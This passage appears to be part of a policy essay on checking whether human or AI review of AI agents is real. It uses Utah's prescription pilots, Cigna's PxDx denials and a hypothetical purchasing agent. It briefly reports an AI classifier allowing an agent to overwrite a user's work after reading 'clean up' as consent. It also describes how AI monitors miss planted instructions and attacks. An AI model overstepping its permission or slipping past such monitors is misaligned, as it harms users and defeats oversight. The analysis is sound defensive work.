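Utah has already tightened one of these tests. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 for each group of medications. Under the original rule, the AI could have done well on the drugs that patients renew most often and advanced on others that physicians had hardly checked. Similarly, the purchasing agent could earn a good record by ordering toner, which would not show whether it handles bank details correctly.

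Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address concerns about what happens when physicians start to check only a sample.

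### Who consented to an unread prescription?

By Nolla's third stage, no physician will look at most prescriptions, before or after the patient gets them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician approves every prescription renewal in its pilots, but it counts setting the rules that the AI follows as approval. A physician who sets those rules does approve a class of prescriptions, but not any particular one. That seems tolerable for a renewal, because a doctor originally chose the drug for that patient, but Nolla's patients may never have had a doctor make that choice.

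Sampling preserves answerability better, because each prescription is still issued under a named physician's licence. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello had raised this problem with Doctronic, whose terms disclaimed liability for harm. Under Nolla's contract, an injured patient has someone to sue. But a physician whose name is on thousands of unread prescriptions could easily become a moral crumple zone, unless they can also change the protocol or stop the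 system.

Draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, rejects spot-checks, so it would treat most of these prescriptions as automated. The ICO lists access to medical treatment as something that can make a decision significant. Nolla's second stage would also count as automated because, although a physician reviews every case, the review comes after the prescription.

Utah and the ICO disagree less than this suggests. The ICO's rule determines whether a human took part in a decision about a particular person, so reviewing a 10% sample leaves the other 90% of decisions without human involvement. Utah is deciding whether an AI is safe enough for the state to suspend its usual rules temporarily. British data protection law could allow something similar with the patient's explicit consent and the required safeguards, but the company would have to call the decisions automated. That label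 is more honest, and Utah could use it without changing how the pilot works.

### A 5% sample of the purchasing agent's work

Suppose the clerk checks a random 5% of the purchasing agent's actions, which comes to 10 a day. At three minutes each, this takes half an hour, but any given error, such as a fraudulent payment, has a 95% chance of escaping review.

The odds look very different over a month. In 20 working days the agent makes 40 serious errors, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

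1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

That assumes the clerk recognises every error in the sample. The table also shows the result if the clerk does only as well as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did with the best prompt, or as Anthropic's testers did early in a session.

| Errors the clerk recognises | Average number found in 20 days | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2 | 87% |
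| 76% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 17% | 0.3 | 29% |

A company that uses sampling still has to review carefully, but sampling makes this practical, since half an hour a day is much easier to find than ten hours.

Even a perfect clerk lets about 38 of the month's 40 errors through, but the company can use the sample to estimate how often the agent makes serious errors. If the clerk finds two errors among 200 sampled actions, the estimate is about 1% of all actions, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. A month in which the clerk finds no errors is weak evidence of safety, because with this agent that would happen by luck about one month in eight.

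Sampling is better at revealing a sudden change. Suppose an update to the agent raises its serious errors from 2 a day to 10. A week's sample would then have a 92% chance of containing at least one serious error. Finding one wouldn't prove that the rate had changed, because samples often contain one at the old rate too. But at the old rate, only about 1% of weekly samples would contain three or more, so finding that many is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

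The company could also check the sample before releasing the day's payments, and hold all of them if the clerk finds a serious error. But if two of the 200 actions are errors, the sample will miss both on about nine days in ten.

Auditing a sample of human work also deters dishonesty. An employee who knows the company audits one expense claim in twenty has a reason to be honest on all twenty. The purchasing agent accepts a forged invoice because it fails to detect the forgery, so the prospect of an audit can't make it more careful with that invoice.

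Sampling works worst for errors that are rare and ruinous. If the agent receives one forged invoice a month that could empty the bank account, a 5% sample has only a 46% chance of including any of the twelve that arrive in a year. The company could lose the money before a reviewer sees a forged invoice. Sampling suits errors that are common enough to show up and do little damage individually, such as orders for the wrong quantity of toner. In either case, no human has approved the actions that nobody checks.

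### Should the law count an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer can look at every action, so it avoids the main weakness of sampling. Anthropic describes the classifier in its coding agent as "a substitute for a human approver", and in the company's own test it caught 89% of dangerous commands while people caught 13.6%. This suggests an argument for letting such a reviewer satisfy a legal requirement of supervision:

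1. The law requires human supervision in order to prevent harm.
2. An AI reviewer prevents more harm than a human reviewer.
3. If something serves the purpose of a legal requirement better than what the law requires, the law should count it.
4. The law should therefore count review by an AI as supervision.

People who dislike the idea of an AI reviewer replacing human approval shouldn't dismiss it too quickly. If a legislature, on principle, requires a human reviewer who misses most dangerous actions and forbids an AI reviewer that catches most of them, people will get hurt.

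The first premise holds for only some rules. A rule about fraudulent payments mostly exists to prevent harm. The photographer's right to human involvement in a decision about her also protects her interest in having a person consider her case and answer for the result, and better error detection doesn't give her that.

The second premise depends on which errors the reviewer faces. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were planted, so they weren't the agent's own mistakes. A reviewer similar to the agent may be worst at catching those, because whatever misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer. This concern applies to Anthropic's classifier, which is a Claude model checking Claude.

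Suppose the purchasing agent's 500 serious errors a year include 100 forged invoices. A reviewer that catches 89% of every kind of error misses 55. But if the reviewer tends to miss the same forgeries as the agent, it might miss 90 of them and still catch 89% of the other errors. It would then miss 134 errors in all, mostly forgeries. The figure of 90 is invented, and a real reviewer might share far fewer of the agent's mistakes.

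A reviewer that relies on the same information as the agent can be as bad as one that uses the same model. If both read the same forged email, the reviewer may well reach the same conclusion as the agent, even if a different company built it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. Without those results, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a piece of information. For bank details, it would be better to give the reviewer an independent source, such as the account number that the clerk confirmed with the supplier by phone.

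When Anthropic examined real cases in which the classifier had let a harmful action through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite earlier versions of the work. An AI purchasing reviewer could make the same mistake if the head of purchasing says "sort out the desks on the third floor" and the agent orders forty new ones. An AI reviewer can look for evidence that somebody with authority agreed, but it has no authority to give that agreement itself when the evidence is missing.

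### Who writes the reviewer's rules?

Anthropic, which sells the agent, also writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions. Customers can change which systems the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. Both arrangements create a problem for a legislature that wants to count the classifier as supervision. Anthropic has an interest in a classifier that seldom interrupts, and a customer in a hurry could add exceptions until the classifier blocks almost nothing.

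A law that counted AI reviewers would therefore have to specify how well a particular reviewer, with its settings, performs on errors like those expected in use. Someone other than the seller would need to test the reviewer, and do so again after each significant change. Outside testing can help. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it, and the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

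An improvement like that reaches every customer at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of clerks. But customers also share the reviewer's weaknesses, so a fraudulent invoice that fools a popular AI reviewer may work on everyone who uses it, rather than on just one clerk's company.

### Can "human" be read out of the statute?

Courts often use a law's purpose to interpret a vague word like "meaningful," but "human" isn't vague. If a statute requires two people to witness a will, a video camera doesn't satisfy it, even though the recording is more reliable than either witness's memory. When legislators want to let software stand in for a person, they can say so, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act did by providing that electronic agents can form contracts. So the third premise may be a good reason to amend a law that requires human involvement, but it doesn't justify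 a company acting as if the law had already been amended.

Suppose a law places extra duties on AI systems that operate without supervision. If its threshold test were amended to count an AI reviewer as supervision, a company could escape those duties by running two models instead of one, even though no human would be involved. If the second model makes the system safer, the legislature can reward that directly, for instance with lighter testing requirements, and still call the system autonomous.

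The argument also depends on a false choice between the human and the machine. A legislature can require an effective AI reviewer to prevent harm, without treating the software as a human, and still require a person for the decisions that need someone's consent. It can also make a named manager answerable for the reviewer's settings.

### Software that passes cases to a person

In practice most companies will combine the two. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians were then still reviewing the recommended renewals too, and they agreed with most of them. Once physicians only sample those renewals, they will focus mainly on the 28%, which is reasonable if the AI refers the right cases.

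A company has a financial reason to refer fewer cases to physicians, since every referral takes a physician's time. Utah's AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals, and that companies must treat a referral as the system working correctly. Patients can also ask for a human without giving a reason, which helps because they may notice something the AI missed.

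Anthropic's coding agent involves a person less often. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a useful defence against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but not against a harmful action that the classifier allows, because no human hears about it.

For the purchasing agent, suppose screening software passes 20 actions a day to the clerk, and these include, on average, 1.8 of the day's 2 serious errors. If the clerk reviews those 20 properly, they have supervised them, but not the other 180. Those 180 daily actions still contain about 50 serious errors a year, which the clerk can't find by reviewing the 20 more carefully.

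A sample is most useful here. Checking a random 5% of the 180 would add 9 actions and about 27 minutes to the clerk's day. If the clerk recognises the software's misses, the chance of finding at least one is only about 19% in a month but 92% over a year. When the clerk finds one, the company should look for others like it and change what the software passes on. Until the clerk has checked a sample, the company has no good evidence that the 180 actions are safe to leave alone, because only the software has reviewed them, and its judgement is what the company needs to check.

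## How can an outsider tell real review from a rubber stamp?

A company's records will usually show that someone approved each action. A regulator, a judge or the freelance photographer must work out whether that person assessed the action or just rubber-stamped it. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Outsiders can rarely observe that impact, so they rely on things that are easier to count, and a company can game most of them.

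### Why the approval rate fails

Suppose four clerks each review 200 of the purchasing agent's actions, 2 of them seriously wrong.

| Clerk | Approval rate | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews perfectly | 99% | 2 |
| Rejects two actions at random | 99% | 0.02 on average |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects anything slightly odd, 20 actions in all | 90% | 2 |

The perfect clerk and the random one have the same approval rate, even though the random one catches an error on only about one day in fifty. If a regulator treated 100% approval as suspicious, a company could tell its clerk to reject a couple of toner orders each day and resubmit them in the afternoon.

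Accuracy is no better as a test, since the clerk who approves everything scores 99%, while the one who rejects 20 actions catches both errors but scores only 91%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of a similar problem with AI advice, where equally accurate people can require different amounts of evidence and so make different mistakes.

An approval rate becomes informative when someone knows the error rate from another source. If bank records show that 10% of last month's payments were wrong and the clerk rejected none, the clerk wasn't catching errors.

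### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The time a reviewer spends on each case is better evidence. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether Cigna covered each treatment for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

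Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap treatments, and that the software matches codes without using AI. Cigna says it applies the process to about 50 procedures, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims, and the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

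The 94% figure covers payments made without a doctor, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the claims that the software didn't pay. Cigna's stronger argument is that checking whether two codes match doesn't take long. If its coverage policy is sound, a denial can be correct even if a doctor spent one second on it. But a doctor can't consider in one second whether the patient is an exception to the policy, and considering exceptions is presumably the reason to have a doctor decide.

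Patients sued Cigna, and the main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The judge held that the plan's plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that lets only a physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

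This ruling helps the argument that hurried clicks don't count as review, but it came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

The case is still going. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff, leaving two of the original six. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on how long the doctors really spent on review may not come until more than five years after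 the denials. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### What time and workload can prove

A very short review is strong evidence of a rubber stamp. If a contract takes two minutes to read and the clerk approved the payment in four seconds, the clerk didn't read the contract. If the clerk took four minutes, that is only weak evidence of real review, because they may have spent the time on something else. A legal minimum of three minutes per payment would mostly lead clerks to open a payment, wait and click. Logging which documents a clerk opens makes pretending more tedious, but a clerk can open a document without reading it.

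An average review time can hide rushed approvals. A clerk who spends an hour on one payment and one second on each of the other 199 averages about 19 seconds per payment, so an outsider needs the time for each decision. For batch approvals, the record should show how many actions each click covered.

Dividing reviewers' working hours by the number of decisions gives the most time they could have spent on each one, on average, even if nobody timed the reviews. ProPublica found that one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This check is useful because a company usually has to count its decisions and pay its staff for other reasons, and it is hard to falsify both records consistently. The company can still make the ratio look better by listing people as reviewers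 when they spend most of the day on other work.

An employer's time targets can also help an outsider judge whether reviewers have enough time. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. One doctor recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases well in that time. A company that says its reviewers may take as long as they need should have to disclose any such targets.

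Some laws limit workload directly. The aviation security research centre CASRA (2018) quotes an EU rule that people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes off. On that schedule, the clerk could review for 5 hours and 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, enough for about 106 careful reviews. An inspector can check compliance from a rota, but a clerk who follows the schedule may still not pay attention.

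### Written reasons

One of the denied claims belonged to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's first letter told him only that the test wasn't "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records didn't show a previous deficiency, which would have been hard to document without the test. An outside reviewer then overruled Cigna, which paid the bill.

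The decision in the second letter was bad, but the letter was a good record because its reason was specific enough for an outsider to see what was wrong with it. "Not medically necessary" gave an outsider little to check. Without a patient as persistent as van Terheyden, though, the second letter's reason might never have been scrutinized. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low rate of successful appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were right.

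Written reasons are weak evidence of review because they are easy to manufacture. Cigna says its PxDx letters gave specific reasons, including the relevant coverage policy, but software can insert a policy's name without a doctor having thought about it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn about audits that rely on justifications written afterwards, when a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one. The clerk should therefore write the reason before the payment goes out and include something that wasn't in the agent's summary. For example, a clerk who writes "Phoned the supplier on the number in our 2024 contract, spoke to accounts, new bank confirmed" without making the call is lying, and phone records can expose the lie. Requiring such a note for every toner order would be excessive,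 but it is reasonable for a new bank account or a decision to withhold someone's pay.

### Separating ability from reluctance

None of these measures directly shows whether a reviewer can tell good actions from bad ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, the same theory that helps to explain why people miss rare targets. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, or d′, from how readily they report an error:

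d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here hits are the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects, and false alarms are the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects at random rejects good and bad actions equally often, so their d′ is zero.

The table applies the formula to Anthropic's testers, early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. The false-alarm rates are assumptions, because Anthropic didn't report any.

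| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms (assumed) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

If false alarms stayed at 3%, the testers lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If false alarms fell to 0.5%, the testers kept all of that ability but became much more reluctant to object. The harm is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who can no longer spot the problem may need a break or a better screen, while one who has grown reluctant may respond to a change in incentives, such as no longer having to explain every rejection in writing.

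A d′ of 0.93 is also poor. A clerk with that sensitivity would have to stop about 18% of the good payments, or roughly 35 a day, to catch half of the bad ones. The company would surely tell the clerk to stop fewer payments, and detection would fall again.

A low d′ doesn't prove that the reviewer is at fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss warning signs. If the prompt hides the account number, even a skilled clerk will score close to zero on forged bank details. d′ therefore measures the whole review arrangement reasonably well, which is what a regulator should care about, but it would be unfair to fire a clerk because of a low score.

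To calculate d′, someone must also know which actions were bad. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Even when the answer is a matter of fact, as with a forgery, the company may not learn it for months, if ever. So an outsider needs some errors that are known in advance.

### Planting errors

Airports have the same difficulty, since a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a solution used at many airports, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, then learns whether the answer was right. Many countries require these tests, which also help airports identify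 screeners who miss too much.

The purchasing agent's company could do the same by adding one forged invoice a day to the clerk's queue. The payment software would refuse to send the money whatever the clerk clicked, so the test would be as harmless as Anthropic's. Suppose the clerk catches all of the first 14. If the clerk's true detection rate were 80%, the chance of this would be:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

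It would be even smaller at any lower rate, so the result supports a detection rate above 80% with 95% confidence, though meeting a higher standard would require more tests.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors needed, with none missed |
| --- | --- |
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because a clerk who catches 90% of errors would pass the 14-error test only about 23% of the time. If the company used 22 errors and allowed one miss, which gives the same confidence, that clerk would pass about a third of the time. A longer test would be fairer to good clerks, and research on airport screeners suggests that measuring one person reliably takes about a hundred items.

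The calculation assumes that the company reports every test. If a clerk with an 80% detection rate took the 14-error test twenty times, the clerk would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one perfect score, and the company could show the regulator only that one.

The test should count false alarms too, since a clerk who rejects everything would catch all 14. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, notes that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion" and recommends placing surprising but true statements beside the errors. For the clerk, one might be a genuine supplier's notice that it has changed banks. A perfect hit rate also makes d′ impossible to calculate, because z is infinite at 100%. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of tests. With 14 out of 14, the hit rate becomes 14.5 ÷ 15, or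 96.7%, and with 3% false alarms d′ is about 3.7.

### Clerks who recognise the test

Planted errors measure ordinary vigilance only if the clerk can't recognise them as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied artifacts and implausible scenes that make some airport test images look unrealistic. Fake invoices could have similar flaws, such as reference numbers that are out of sequence. The clerk would then catch every fake and still approve real forgeries. The company can reduce this risk by copying frauds that have fooled it or others, and by also planting some invoices that should be approved, so that recognising an invoice as planted doesn't tell the clerk whether to reject it.

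The clerk can also detect the test if forgeries arrive too often. If all 14 come in one morning, the clerk will be on guard. At one a day, the test takes nearly three weeks, but serious errors rise only from 2 in 200 to 3 in 201.

The company may want its clerk to pass, so it shouldn't be the only one choosing the errors. It could plant crude forgeries or warn the clerk when the test is coming. A regulator or an independent tester could write the errors and choose the dates instead. Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because catching 14 changed bank accounts is no evidence that the clerk would notice double billing.

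The 14 three-minute reviews take only about 42 minutes of the clerk's time, but convincing forgeries take work to make. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect proper tests of oversight to require a lot of expertise, and they worry about small businesses. They also think it is unclear how often to repeat a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding testing when the checklist's results aren't clear enough. That seems right for a firm whose agent buys stationery. But if an agent can empty a bank account, the company should test from the start, because a checklist can confirm that the clerk was trained but not that the training worked.

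### When the decision concerns a real person

Planting a forged invoice without hurting anyone is fairly easy, but planting an error in the photographer's case could hurt her. If the company added a false accusation of double billing to her file and the clerk believed it, she could lose her pay, or at least wait longer for it. Even if the software blocked that outcome, the accusation might stay in her file.

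The company should instead invent a freelancer, some invoices, and a false accusation that a careful clerk could disprove by comparing the invoices. To test for bias, it could submit the same evidence under different names on different days. This is harder when the clerk is supposed to phone the freelancer and hear their side, though a colleague could play the part. An insurer could test its doctors the same way, using invented patients whose claims the software wrongly marks for denial, as long as it sends no letters.

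If the clerk misses most of the planted false accusations, some of the real people whose pay the clerk agreed to withhold that month were probably innocent too, and the company should reopen their cases. That obligation gives the company a reason to avoid testing, so the law would have to require it.

### Who has to prove it?

In the Cigna case, three of the six original patients lost their legal claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that the software had handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that a PxDx denial always came with a particular letter and that none of the three had one, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The officer may well have been right, but the patients could hardly have checked, since the records belonged to Cigna. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Uber had to prove that its reviewers did real work, and it lost because it couldn't.

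The Amsterdam approach suits a threshold test better. A company that says a human supervised its agent is asking for lighter rules, and it controls the evidence. It can easily log a review as it happens, while an outsider may need years of litigation and two million pages of documents to reconstruct it. If the records are missing, the law should presume that nobody reviewed the action, because otherwise a careless company would benefit from keeping no records.

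One reasonable objection is that a small firm may have reviewed everything carefully but kept poor notes. Such a firm would lose only the lighter treatment, and the law could require less of it when little is at stake. Another is that detailed logs put clerks under surveillance, so the law should limit the use of those logs to checking the review process. Where a penalty is criminal, the prosecution should still have to prove its case. Under an oversight duty, the company could be required to produce its records and the regulator to show that the review fell short.

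Britain's regulator already advises companies to record what their reviewers did. To let an outsider check the purchasing agent's clerk, the company would need to keep:

- what the clerk's screen showed for each proposed action, including anything it left out that the clerk had to open separately
- which documents the clerk opened, when they decided, and how many actions the click covered
- the clerk's decision, with a written reason where the stakes justify one
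- how long the clerk had been working, how many requests were waiting, and any targets for speed
- errors, complaints and successful appeals that came to light later
- every seeded test, including the failures

The photographer should be able to see the log entries about her own case, and the regulator needs to see all the entries. The company shouldn't publish the seeded tests, because a fraudster could learn from them which forgeries the clerk misses. It should store the log where neither the clerk nor the head of purchasing can edit it, since both have a reason to make it look better after a bad payment.
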